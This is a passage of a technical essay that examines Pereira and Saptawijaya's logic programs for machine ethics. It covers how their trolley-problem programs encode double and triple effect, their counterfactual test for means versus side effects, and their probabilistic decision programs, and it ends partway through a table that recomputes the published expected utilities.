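| Man-in-front | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |
| Drop Man | Watch | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |

Footbridge(a) has both John and the rock next to Ian, and Footbridge(b) has one or the other. Some action names in the original table differ from those in the printed code. For example, the action in Man-in-front is `throwing_switch(rock)` in the table and `throwing_switch` in the code. The programs that produced the table probably differed slightly from those in the article.

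Pereira and Saptawijaya say that the constraints leave only permissible actions. If so, the middle column alone reproduces Mikhail's verdicts. It includes throwing the switch in Bystander, Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge, and omits the actions that use John's body in Footbridge, Drop Man and the two double-effect versions of Loop Track.

The last column shows what the agent should do. Mikhail instead asked people whether Hank *may* throw the switch, and most said yes. The final output for Bystander contains only throwing the switch, so by the program's standard Hank should throw it and may not just watch. This claim is stronger than the one double effect makes, and it comes entirely from the preference for fewer deaths.

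The two columns don't quite correspond to "permissible" and "best". Double effect also requires a proportionate reason for causing harm, so it would forbid killing six people as a side effect of saving five. The constraint allows that action because the killing is labelled `ni_kill`, and only the preference rules remove it. To find what double effect permits, a user would therefore need the constraint and some of the preference rules, but not the one that removes watching.

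### The row that the printed rules do not produce

The printed preference rules don't produce the table's result for Loop Track(c). Both comparison rules require an ending that contains `ni_kill(K)`, and this program has none. Its rescues end in `standing_hitting` or `placing_hitting`, which don't include a number of deaths. Neither comparison rule applies, so all four scenarios would survive instead of the two in the table.

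Adding the missing number doesn't solve the problem. If `standing_hitting` counted as one unintended death, the first rule would remove every scenario in which five people die, including the one in which the loop is empty and Ned watches, which the table keeps. The comparison has the same fault here as in Footbridge(b), since it would reject a decision Ned makes when the loop is empty because of a rescue that needs a man on the loop.

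The empty loop poses a further difficulty, because once the constraint has excluded the shove, five people die whether Ned watches or throws the switch. The table keeps watching as an option and drops throwing the switch, although the number of deaths gives no reason to choose between them. It is sensible to prefer leaving the switch alone when throwing it would achieve nothing, but that is an additional principle.

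The following two rules would produce the published row:

```
elim([end(die(N)), man_stand_sidetrack]).
elim([freely_goto_maintrack]).
```

The first rules out watching when a man on the loop could stop the trolley with his body. The second rules out the pointless throw. Pereira and Saptawijaya may have used something similar, but the article gives only the comparison rules and the rule about the rock next to Ian. The result for triple effect, philosophically the most interesting in the table, therefore depends on preferences that readers have to reconstruct.

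### What makes a killing intentional

In every double-effect program except Bystander, the same pair of rules decides whether a killing is intentional. If a human stops or slows the trolley, the ending has the label `i_kill`. If an object does, the label is `ni_kill`. The two cases with a footbridge and a switch show how this works. In Drop Man, the switch drops whatever is on the bridge:

```
drop(X) ← on(Z,X), consider(throwing_switch(Z)).
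kill(1) ← drop(X), human(X).
stop_train(X) ← drop(X), heavy(X).
```

In Collapse Bridge, it brings down the bridge itself:

```
collapse(X) ← consider(throwing_switch(X)).
kill(1) ← human(Y), on(X,Y), collapse(X).
stop_train(X) ← heavy(X), collapse(X).
```

John dies in both cases. In the first, he is the X that stops the trolley, so the ending is `i_kill(1)`. In the second, X is the bridge, so the ending is `ni_kill(1)`. The program determines what stopped the trolley and applies the corresponding label, so the programmer doesn't have to mark one case "impermissible" and the other "permissible".

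The programmer decided that stopping a trolley with a human body amounts to intentional killing and wrote that into the rule, so the program doesn't derive it. In these programs, "intentional" describes the physical role of a body, and nothing represents what the agent plans or wants.

This makes no difference to the six standard cases, but it does if we change them a little. Suppose Hank has a grudge against John and throws the switch because he wants him dead. The usual statement of double effect requires that the agent not intend the bad effect, so Hank fails the test. The program still derives `ni_kill(1)` and recommends throwing the switch.

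An error in the other direction is possible in Man-in-front, where a man called Jack stands on the side track in front of a rock. The relevant part of the program is:

```
side_track.  human(jack).  in_front_of(rock, jack).
on_side(rock).  heavy(rock).  inanimate_object(rock).

slowdown_train(X) ← turn_side, on_side(X), heavy(X).
kill(1) ← turn_side, human(Y), on_side(X), in_front_of(X,Y).
```

Jack is on the side track in the story, but the program represents this only indirectly, through `in_front_of`. Suppose that Jack is heavy, and that a programmer adds the facts `on_side(jack)` and `heavy(jack)`. The program then derives that Jack slows the trolley. From this it also derives `i_kill(1)`, so the constraint forbids throwing the switch. Adding these facts reverses the verdict even though the rock would have stopped the trolley without Jack and the agent's plan doesn't depend on hitting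 him.

A later paper by Pereira and Saptawijaya, *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, instead tests whether the five would still have been saved if the man had not been hit, which requires no `i_kill` label. In *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, Saptawijaya and Pereira list recognising the intentions behind actions as one of the capabilities a moral reasoning system needs. They planned to add it using existing research on intention recognition.

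### Swapping one doctrine for the other

Replacing double effect with triple effect should reverse the answer on Loop Track but not on Footbridge. In the 2009 programs, this requires changing more than the one-line definition of intentional killing, because each version of that line works only with the labels Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote it for. The table below shows what each definition forbids in three of the printed programs.

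| Program | Double-effect definition | Triple-effect definition |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Forbids shoving the man | Forbids nothing |
| Loop Track(a) | Forbids turning the trolley towards the man | Forbids nothing |
| Loop Track(c) | Forbids nothing | Forbids shoving the man onto the loop |

Under triple effect, the program gives the wrong answer for Footbridge. Shoving John leads to `i_kill(1)`, but the triple-effect definition covers only `placing_hitting`, so the program permits the shove. If the rock is there too, the preferences remove watching because shoving the rock kills nobody. They do not remove shoving John, since no rule compares `i_kill` with anything. The program would therefore recommend shoving John and shoving the rock equally.

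Double effect also gives the wrong result in Loop Track(c). The doctrine should forbid hitting the man whether he was already on the loop or Ned shoved him there, but the double-effect definition matches neither ending, so both are allowed. Loop Track(a) is the only case where the swap changes the result as it should, and there the triple-effect definition permits hitting John only because it doesn't match any ending in the program.

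So changing the doctrine means changing the labels of the scenario too. This is a fault in how the programs describe endings, and logic programming doesn't require it. Suppose that every program recorded two things in the same words: `stops(X)`, if X stops or slows the trolley, and `placed(X)`, if the agent's action puts X in its path. The two definitions would then be:

```
intentional_killing ← human(X), stops(X).               (double effect)
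intentional_killing ← human(X), stops(X), placed(X).    (triple effect)
```

Double effect and triple effect both forbid the shove in Footbridge and the switch in Drop Man, because in each case the agent puts a man in front of the trolley and his body stops it. Both allow the action in Man-in-front and Collapse Bridge, where an object stops the trolley. In the ordinary Loop Track, the man stops the trolley but was already standing there, so double effect forbids throwing the switch and triple effect allows it. In the version with the empty loop, both forbid the shove. Switching doctrines now takes a change to one line, which correctly changes only the answer for the ordinary Loop Track.

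The double-effect definition would still get the heavy Jack wrong, and neither definition takes account of Hank's grudge. Someone would also have to write the rules for `stops` and `placed` in each new story. The two definitions show only that a doctrine can be independent of the particular case if the programs share a vocabulary.

### A toolkit for writing down moral rules

Pereira and Saptawijaya could fairly reply that they never set out to infer intentions. They wanted users of their toolkit to write moral rules "as declaratively as possible", which means stating the rules and letting the system find the decisions that follow. On that view, `i_kill` is part of the user's input. The system is meant to generate the options, trace their consequences and apply the rules consistently, and it mostly does.

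In their later survey, Saptawijaya and Pereira also acknowledge that the definition of intentional killing "depends on rules in each case considered", as well as on the choice of doctrine. *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics* (Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2015) presents this kind of detail as an advantage because it allows a program to distinguish a moral case from similar ones. That is true of Loop Track and Man-in-front, which differ in the program as they do in the story. But the programmer has to know which details matter morally before writing the facts, and leaving out `on_side(jack)` is one of the choices that keep the verdict on Man-in-front correct.

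A toolkit should at least let someone else apply an existing rule to a new case. The double-effect rule partly passes this test. It would work unchanged for many stories in which something has to block a trolley, but not for one in which a surgeon kills one patient to give his organs to five others. Nothing in that story stops a train, so the programmer would need a new rule to conclude that the killing is intentional. The triple-effect rule fails the test even for Footbridge. *Modeling morality using logic programming*, a chapter of Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2016 book, still uses ACORDA's constraints and preferences to model permissibility in the trolley cases.

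## How counterfactuals separate means from side effects

The 2009 programs treat a killing as intentional if its ending has the label that the programmer chose for intentional killings. QUALM, the group's later system, doesn't need such labels. It removes the harm from the story, keeps the background that led up to it, and checks whether the agent would still have reached the goal. Hitting the man with the trolley was a side effect if the five people would have survived without it, and a means of saving them if they would have died.

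This requires a way to evaluate counterfactuals of the form "if X had been true, Y would have been true". Pereira and Saptawijaya adapted a procedure by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which calculates the probability that Y would have been true, given the evidence. Their version leaves out the probabilities and classifies the counterfactual as valid or not valid.

### The three steps

An ordinary rule is not enough to evaluate a counterfactual. Given the rule `b ← a`, abduction can explain `b` by assuming `a`. But the rule can't settle whether `b` would have been false without `a`, because any "if a, then b" statement is trivially true when `a` is false. The system has to force `a` to be false and then work out the consequences again. The procedure is:

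1. Find assumptions that explain what actually happened, and add them to the program as facts (abduction).
2. Force the "if" part of the counterfactual to hold, whatever its normal causes (intervention).
3. Work out what follows, and check that the "then" part holds and that the result satisfies the integrity constraints (prediction).

Someone who says "if there had been no lightning, there would have been no fire" implies that there was lightning and a fire. The system therefore takes the opposite of each part of the counterfactual as an observation to explain. The user can add other observations. If no set of assumptions explains all the observations, the counterfactual is not valid, and the procedure stops at step 1.

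To intervene, the system gives each statement B in the "if" part two switches, `make(B)` and `make_not(B)`. It adds the rule `B ← make(B)` and adds the condition `not make_not(B)` to every rule that concludes B. If there is no such rule, it adds `B ← not make_not(B)`. Turning on `make_not(B)` blocks every way of deriving B, while turning on `make(B)` makes B true without its usual causes.

QUALM keeps all the rules in the program because it may still need them to justify a conclusion or find an error. It also assigns the intervention a time. If the original events happened at time 1 and the present is time 2, QUALM places the intervention at 1.01, just after the events. It can cancel the intervention at 1.02 and return to the real history.

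The standard example in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* is a forest fire. With full words in place of the published single letters, the program is:

```
fire ← barbecue, dry_leaves.
fire ← no_barbecue, lightning, dry_leaves, leaves_on_ground.
lightning ← storm.
leaves_on_ground ← storm.
dry_leaves.
```

The abducibles are `storm`, `barbecue` and their opposites. Suppose someone observes lightning, a fire and leaves on the ground. Only a storm explains the lightning, so the two possible explanations are a storm without a barbecue and a storm with one.

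Take the storm without a barbecue. To test whether there would have been a fire without the lightning, the system changes the lightning rule and adds another:

```
lightning ← storm, not make_not(lightning).
lightning ← make(lightning).
```

It then turns on `make_not(lightning)`. Without lightning, neither rule for `fire` applies, so the counterfactual is valid. If there was also a barbecue, the forest burns anyway, so the counterfactual is not valid. The statement "even if there had been no lightning, there would still have been a fire" is then valid. Pereira and Saptawijaya call such a statement a semifactual. Unlike a counterfactual, it has a "then" part that is true in fact, so step 1 has to explain the fire and not its absence.

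The answer can therefore depend on which explanation is used. Pereira and Saptawijaya use constraints or preferences to choose one, and here they prefer the explanation with fewer events. They also suggest that a cautious user could require the counterfactual to hold under every explanation, while a less cautious user could require it to hold under at least one.

In both cases, the storm still happens and the leaves still fall. The system doesn't infer from the absence of lightning that there was no storm. This lets the procedure separate an effect of an action from the action itself.

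The procedure also reproduces some well-known differences between counterfactuals and ordinary "if" statements. In one example, a woman marries if she is pregnant, and people criticise her if she is pregnant and unmarried. She is pregnant and married. If she had not been pregnant, she would not have married, and if she had not married, people would have criticised her. It does not follow that people would have criticised her if she had not been pregnant, and the procedure correctly finds that counterfactual invalid.

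### The moral test and the two bombers

For an action that causes a harm E and reaches a goal G, the test is whether this counterfactual is valid:

> If E had not occurred, G would not have been reached.

If the counterfactual is valid, E was a means to G, and double effect forbids the action. Otherwise, E was a side effect, and the test permits the action. The programmer still has to specify the harm and the goal, but not how they are related. *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* presents this as an advantage over integrity constraints, which apply only if the programmer has described the case in the right detail.

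Pereira and Saptawijaya first try the test on a standard pair of cases from the philosophy of war. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, which also ends the war, and foresees that the raid will kill the same number of civilians. The terror bombing program is a single chain:

```
end_war ← terrorise_enemy.
terrorise_enemy ← kill_civilians.
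kill_civilians ← hit_civilian_target.
hit_civilian_target ← terror_bombing.
```

Civilians died and the war ended, and the only explanation for these observations is `terror_bombing`. The intervention makes `kill_civilians` false, although the bombs still hit the civilian target. The enemy is then not terrorised and the war does not end, so the counterfactual "if civilians had not been killed, the war would not have ended" is valid. Killing civilians was therefore a means to ending the war, and the raid is impermissible under the doctrine of double effect.

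The tactical bombing program branches:

```
end_war ← hit_military_target.
hit_military_target ← tactical_bombing.
kill_civilians ← tactical_bombing.
```

The observations are the same, and `tactical_bombing` explains them. The intervention again makes `kill_civilians` false, but this time the bombs still destroy the military target and the war still ends. The counterfactual is not valid, so the deaths were a side effect and the raid is permissible.

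The philosopher Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, had earlier looked for a question that the two bombers would answer differently. He considered whether each would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that the raid would kill no civilians. The answer depends on what else changes with this belief:

- If nothing else changes, neither bomber cancels. The terror bomber still expects to lower morale, and the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory.
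- If each bomber also draws every causal conclusion from the belief, both cancel. The tactical bomber thinks that bombs can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, so a raid without deaths would have to be one that missed.
- If each bomber changes only his beliefs about what the deaths would cause, the terror bomber cancels and the tactical bomber doesn't.

The intervention in the programs works like the last of these. It removes the deaths and their effects but leaves the bombing in place.

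Bennett did not think this distinction helped double effect much, because he could not see why it should matter morally whether the bomber needs what follows from the deaths or what precedes them. Both bombers would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, the tactical bomber because it would be evidence that his bombs had hit the factory. The programs make the distinction precise, but they do not explain why it should matter morally.

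Bennett's question is also about the bombers' beliefs, but the programs contain only events and rules. Pereira and Saptawijaya say they evaluate the counterfactuals from the agent's point of view, so the rules should describe the situation as the agent understood it. Even then, the test uses only the goal the programmer gives it, so like the 2009 programs, it does not account for Hank's grudge against John.

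### Loop and Loop-Push

The new program for Loop is:

```
saved ← hit.
hit ← trolley_on_side, man_on_side.
trolley_on_side ← divert.
man_on_side.
```

The test for double effect is the counterfactual "if the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have survived". The only explanation for `hit` and `saved` is `divert`. The rule for `hit` gets the extra condition `not make_not(hit)`, so the intervention `make_not(hit)` blocks that rule. Nothing else in the program leads to `saved`, so the counterfactual is valid. Hitting the man was therefore a means of saving the five, and double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

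To apply triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya check whether somebody had to put the man on the track. They test the counterfactual "if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him". If the counterfactual is valid, the agent placed the man there to be hit, and triple effect forbids the action. In Loop the counterfactual is not valid, so they conclude that triple effect permits diverting the trolley.

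Loop-Push is the variant with an empty side track and an extra shove. The fact `man_on_side` becomes a rule, and `push` becomes an abducible:

```
man_on_side ← push.
```

Now `hit` and `saved` require two assumptions, `divert` and `push`. Blocking `hit` still means the five die. Blocking `push` leaves the side track empty, so the trolley hits nobody. Both counterfactuals are valid, and both doctrines forbid the push.

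| | Loop | Loop-Push |
|---|---|---|
| If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have survived | Valid | Valid |
| If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him | Not valid | Valid |
| Double effect | Forbids diverting the trolley | Forbids the push |
| Triple effect | Permits diverting the trolley | Forbids the push |

These results match the doctrines without using the labels `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting`. However, the push counterfactual is "not valid" in the Loop column for an odd reason. Step 1 requires an explanation for both a push and a hit, but nobody pushed anyone in Loop, and the program has no fact, rule or abducible for `push`. Without an explanation, the procedure stops before any intervention.

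Pereira and Saptawijaya infer from the failure at step 1 that the trolley would have hit the man even without a push, "just because he is already on the side track". That is true of the story, but the failure shows only that the program can't account for a push. If the agent had tied the man to the track an hour earlier, and the programmer had recorded only the result, `man_on_side`, a counterfactual about the tying would fail in the same way, even though the tying put him there.

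The semifactual "even if nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would still have hit him" isn't valid either, because its step 1 must explain the same push and the same hit.

Saptawijaya and Pereira handle a similar case better in their survey. The man on the loop is too light to stop the trolley, so the agent pushes a heavy cart from a bridge onto the track. The agent does not know that a heavy man is inside the cart. To test whether the trolley would have hit this man if nobody had pushed him, Saptawijaya and Pereira first add a hypothetical push of the man to the background and then remove it by intervention. The trolley still hits him, because he is inside the cart. This time the counterfactual fails at step 3, after the system has worked out what would have happened. The same method works for Loop. After the hypothetical push is added and blocked, `man_on_side` is still a fact and the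 trolley still hits the man.

A user also has to know which action to test. In Drop Man, throwing the switch drops a man into the trolley's path, so there is no push to ask about. The user could ask instead whether the trolley would have hit him if the agent had not thrown the switch, but would then have to condemn the agent in the ordinary Loop as well as in Drop Man. A better test would be whether the man would have been on the track without the agent's action. He would have been there in Loop, but not in Drop Man or Loop-Push.

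Even with this repair, the test covers only what the agent did. In *Intention and Genocide*, Kamm (2025) proposes a test based on what the agent *would* do. In her example, an army bombs a military facility, foreseeing that civilians will die and that their community will be too busy grieving to rebuild it quickly. Without that delay, the bombing would be pointless. The army would therefore call off the raid if it expected no deaths, so the usual counterfactual test implies that it intends them. Kamm disagrees. Her test is whether the army would do something further to kill the civilians if the bombs destroyed the facility but killed nobody, even if doing so were easy and safe. If it would not, it bombed the facility because civilians would die, but not in order to kill them.

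By that standard, two people who divert the trolley in Loop could differ, since one might push the man back onto the track if he stepped off and the other might not. The Loop program is the same for both because it has no rules about what either is prepared to do.

### Testing for death instead of impact

The harm tested in Loop is the trolley hitting the man. But the reason for objecting to this is that it kills him, and the published program has no statement about his death. The next variation, which does not come from Pereira and Saptawijaya, adds one rule to Loop:

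```
die ← hit.
```

The test is now "if the man had not died, the five would not have survived". Diverting the trolley still explains what happened. The intervention blocks `die`, but the trolley still hits the man and his body still stops it, so the five survive. The counterfactual is therefore not valid, which makes his death a side effect and changes the verdict from forbidden to permissible. The same would happen in Footbridge, where the agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley but doesn't need him to die.

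Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Philippa Foot raised it with a story about explorers in a flooding cave. A fat man blocks their only way out, and they have dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they intended only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But she also saw that it was hard to say how close a harm must be to what someone literally aims at before it counts as part of the aim.

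In Bennett's version, the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they came back to life afterwards. The general difficulty, as Stuchlik (2021) describes it in *The Closeness Problem*, is that if intentions are this fine-grained, agents almost never need to intend harm, and double effect then forbids very little.

The published terror bombing program avoids Bennett's objection because the killing leads directly to the terror. Suppose instead that the enemy is terrorised if the civilians seem dead. A programmer could then write either of these rules:

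```
seem_dead ← kill_civilians.
seem_dead ← hit_civilian_target.
```

With only the first line, blocking the killing also prevents the terror, so the deaths are a means. With only the second, the deaths are a side effect and the raid is permissible. *Plans and their Accomplishment* replies to Bennett that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by making them dead, so he does intend their deaths. This reply matches the first line, but the same work accepts that it doesn't answer more sophisticated cases. It doesn't help in Loop either, where the man's impact stops the trolley and his death contributes nothing.

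Some defenders of double effect draw very fine distinctions. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person whose only defence against an attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas allow that this person may intend only to incapacitate the attacker, even while foreseeing that the flames will kill him. Someone applying this view to Loop could accept that the man's death is unintended, but would need another reason to forbid the shove in Footbridge.

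Others count as intended anything sufficiently close to what the agent strictly intends. This would give the right answer if death counted as close to being hit by a trolley, but it needs a criterion of closeness, and Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, find that notion obscure. *What have I done?* rejects a metaphysical criterion and relies on people's shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. On that understanding, blowing a man to pieces is killing him. This approach is plausible for people, but a programmer would have to write down the shared understanding case by case, and the entries would be much like the labels that the counterfactual test was meant to replace.

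Warren Quinn's reply is the easiest to program. He replaces the question of whether the agent intends the harm with whether the agent deliberately involves someone in something, because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and harms them as a result. QUALM could check this with two counterfactuals. In Loop with the extra rule, they are:

- If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have survived.
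- If the trolley had not hit the man, he would not have died.

Both counterfactuals are valid, so this counts as what Quinn calls direct agency, even though the man's death was not useful. In Bystander, only the counterfactual about the man's death is valid, so his death remains a side effect. The 2009 programs already came close to this idea, because they used the label `i_kill` whenever a human body stopped the trolley and somebody died. Quinn thought that direct agency required a greater benefit to justify it, but not that it was always wrong.

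Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's definition covers too much. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and would feel awkward with Sam sitting nearby, so he gets Sam to leave by lying about some music at a coffeehouse. On the way there, a drunk driver kills Sam. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, but Jack hardly aimed at evil. His act would also count as wrong under the two counterfactuals, because without the trip he would not have had his chance with Mary and Sam would not have died.

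One could require that the harm come from the exact feature of the situation that served the agent's purpose. That would clear Jack, who needed Sam only to be out of the library. But it would arguably also clear the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead, so the closeness problem would return. Requiring that the agent foresee the harm would clear Jack more simply. Fischer and colleagues also consider that version but still find Quinn's form of the doctrine morally implausible.

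The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing the contrast between abortion and hysterectomy, concludes that "no clear resolution of this problem has emerged", so it would be unfair to expect QUALM to supply one. But the published verdict on Loop depends on testing `hit` rather than `die`, and the three-step procedure gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Backup causes

The counterfactual test treats a harm as a means only if the agent could not have reached the goal without it. This goes wrong if something else would have done the same job. The next program is also not from the published work. It puts a rock on the loop behind the man, which the trolley hits only if it doesn't hit him first:

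```
saved ← hit.
saved ← hit_rock.
hit ← trolley_on_side, man_on_side.
hit_rock ← trolley_on_side, rock_behind, not hit.
trolley_on_side ← divert.
man_on_side.
rock_behind.
```

When the agent diverts the trolley, it hits the man and stops before reaching the rock. To test whether hitting him was a means, the system blocks `hit`. The trolley then runs into the rock and the five survive anyway. The counterfactual is therefore not valid, and the test classifies hitting the man as a side effect, even though his body stopped the trolley.

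The verdict is defensible, because an agent who knows about the rock doesn't need the man, and the case is much like Man-in-front with a heavy Jack. But if the rock were replaced by a second heavy man, the trolley would hit him if it missed the first, and the five would still survive. Adding this second potential victim would therefore make the test permit diverting the trolley, even though the agent could save the five only by using somebody's body, which double effect forbids.

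The problem also affects the cart example. Saptawijaya and Pereira report that the counterfactual "if the trolley had missed the heavy man, the five would have died" is valid, and they conclude that hitting him was instrumental. But in their printed program, the trolley also hits the cart, which is heavy enough to stop it. The cart would have saved the five even if the trolley had missed the man, so the counterfactual is not valid in the program as printed.

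*Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* discusses a case of this kind, in which two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together and the killings by either one are enough to terrorise the enemy. If only one country had killed no civilians, the war would still have ended, so testing each country separately would make both sets of killings side effects. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore treat the raid as the joint action of a single agent and test what would have happened if neither country had killed civilians. In that case the war would not have ended, so the killings were a means to ending it, and double effect forbids the raid.

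A similar change works for the two men on the loop. If the trolley had not hit the first man and the second had not been there, the five would have died. But this method can classify almost anything as a means if the user removes enough along with it. In Man-in-front, the rock stops the trolley and hitting the man does not help. If the trolley had not hit the man and the rock had not been there, the five would have died. The combined test would therefore forbid throwing the switch, which is supposed to be permissible. The procedure has no rule for which things to remove together, so the user would need to know.

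Philosophers of double effect have noticed that a means need not be necessary. *Terrorism and Several Moral Distinctions* (Kamm 2006) lists the difference between necessary and non-necessary means among the distinctions that may bear on the morality of terrorism. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* defends a definition that doesn't require necessity, under which an agent intends an effect if it is the agent's end or if the agent believes it belongs to the causal sequence leading to that end.

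On this definition, an agent who expects the trolley to stop against the first man intends to hit him, no matter who or what is behind him. The agent still doesn't intend the man's death, since the death isn't part of the sequence that saves the five. To apply this definition, a program would have to trace which events actually led to the rescue, as some later logic programs for ethics do, as well as work out what would have happened without one of them.

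## How the programs judge under uncertainty

In the 2009 programs and the counterfactual tests, every action has a known result. Five people die if Hank watches, and one dies if he throws the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that many debates in ethics rely on idealised cases like this, in which agents have perfect information. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012) added probabilities to the trolley cases. Two of its programs are for an agent who doesn't know exactly what each choice will lead to, and a third is for a jury that doesn't know what the agent did.

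### A decision system and a probabilistic language

The programs combine two existing systems. Evolution Prospection generates the possible decisions and chooses between them, while P-log calculates probabilities.

Pereira and Han describe the first system in *Evolution Prospection in Decision Making*. It keeps ACORDA's expectations, constraints and preferences, but leaves the search for assumptions to a separate abduction system, ABDUAL. A preference between finished scenarios has this form:

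```
Ai << Aj ← holds_given(Li, Ai), holds_given(Lj, Aj).
```

Scenario Ai is better than scenario Aj if Li is true in Ai and Lj is true in Aj. As with inspection in ACORDA, the system can't make new assumptions while it checks these conditions.

Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, present P-log as a language for combining logical rules with probabilities. The stable models of a P-log program are its possible worlds, and the probability of a statement is how strongly a rational agent who knew only the program would believe it. Here is one of their examples:

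```
a : {1, 2, 3}.
random(a).
pr(a = 1) = 1/2.
```

There are three possible worlds, one for each value of `a`. The program gives the first a probability of 1/2. It provides no reason to favour either of the others, so they get 1/4 each.

P-log also distinguishes observing something from bringing it about. An observation, `obs`, rules out the worlds that don't fit it. An action, `do`, forces a value, much like the interventions in the counterfactual procedure. The moral programs use only observations.

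Han and colleagues use a version of P-log that runs in XSB Prolog, so an Evolution Prospection program can ask for a probability anywhere in its rules. A probability can determine whether an assumption is available, whether a constraint applies or which scenario is better. In the last case, the usual measure is expected utility. The programmer lists the relevant consequences of each scenario and gives each consequence X a probability Pr(X) and a utility U(X), a number for how good or bad it is. The expected utility is the sum of Pr(X) × U(X) over the list, and the preference rule is:

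```
Ai << Aj ← expected_utility(Ai, Ui), expected_utility(Aj, Uj), Ui > Uj.
```

A consequence that the programmer leaves off the list has no effect on the decision.

### The revised Bystander case

In the original story, the five people on the track can't get off in time. In the revised version, they may be able to help each other escape. In a simplified notation, with P for any of the five and `|` for "given that", the program's probabilities are:

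```
pr(helped(P)) = 3/5.
pr(die(P) | helped(P)) = 4/10.
pr(die(P) | not helped(P)) = 1.
```

Each person gets help with probability 0.6. Someone who gets help dies with probability 0.4, and someone who gets no help is certain to die. Each person's overall chance of dying is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64.

The program treats the five people's fates as independent, so the probability that all of them die is 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The preference rule multiplies this by five. The result, 0.54, is less than the one death that throwing the switch would cause, so the program chooses to watch. If a person who gets help dies with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the chance that all five die rises to 0.254. Five times this is 1.27, so the program throws the switch. The decision changes when the chance that all five die passes 1/5.

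Han and colleagues take this to show that a system has to consider how uncertain the relevant facts are. But the verdict to watch depends on the program leaving out some possible outcomes. Its only ending for watching is that all five people die, so four deaths count the same as none.

The following calculation, which is not in the article, includes the other outcomes. If each of five people has a 0.64 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, and the chance that at least two die is about 94%. Throwing the switch kills one person, so a program that minimises expected deaths should throw it.

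To correct this, the program need only query P-log for the probability that a given person dies, instead of the probability that all five die. The existing preference rule would then multiply 0.64 by five to get 3.2 expected deaths. The program would throw the switch even if help always worked, because two people in five would still get no help and the expected number of deaths from watching would be two.

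The published verdict also depends on assuming that the five people's fates are independent, which is odd in a story where they help each other. If they always escaped together or died together, each person's risk would still be 0.64 and the expected number of deaths would still be 3.2, but the chance that all five die would rise to 0.64, and the unchanged program would throw the switch.

### The revised Footbridge case

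In the new Footbridge story, Ian is on the bridge next to a man, and a switch below can turn the trolley onto an empty side track. If Ian shoves the man, the man may land near the switch, survive and throw it. Or he may land on the track, where he is certain to die, although his body may stop the trolley. If he survives, he may take revenge on Ian.

Han and colleagues ran the program with eleven settings. The first four columns of numbers below are probabilities, and the next two are expected utilities, rounded to three decimal places.

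| Row | Man lands near the switch | Man dies if he lands there | Person on the track dies despite help | Man takes revenge if alive | Watching | Shoving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | −0.840 | −0.757 | Shove |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.389 | −0.433 | Watch |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.840 | −1.422 | Watch |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.840 | −1.805 | Watch |
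| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.389 | −0.188 | Shove |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.389 | −1.162 | Watch |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.156 | −0.1 | Shove |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.156 | −0.2 | Watch |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | −5 | −0.2 | Shove |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −5 | −2 | Shove |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −5 | −6 | Watch |

Their main conclusions from the table are that Ian has more reason to watch if the five are likely to escape by helping each other (row 2 against row 1), if the man is likely to die from the shove (row 6 against row 5), or if he is likely to take revenge (row 3 against row 1).

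The table's scores differ from those calculated with the printed formulas in two ways that the article doesn't mention. The first difference is in the column for watching, where the score is −5 times the chance that all five people die. With the printed helping probability of 3/5, the score in row 1 would be −0.537, but the published score is −0.840. That score requires a helping probability of 1/2, which gives each person a 0.7 chance of dying, so the chance that all five die is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. The other scores for watching also fit 1/2, except in rows 9 to 11, where help makes no difference.

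With 1/2, the formulas also reproduce every score for shoving except the one in row 6. Row 1 works like this:

| Consequence of the shove | Probability in the program | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man lands on the track and his body stops the trolley | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | −1 | −0.120 |
| He lands on the track, his body doesn't stop the trolley, and the five die | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.168 = 0.030 | −6 | −0.182 |
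| He lands near the switch, survives and throws it | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| He dies near the switch, and the five die | 0.5 × 0.168 = 0.084 | −5 | −0.420 |
| He survives and takes revenge | 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.0035 | −10 | −0.035 |
| Total | | | −0.757 |

In row 6, the published score of −1.162 fits only a revenge probability of 0.2, not the printed 0.01. This changes the decision:

| Settings for row 6 | Watching | Shoving | Decision |
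|---|---|---|---|
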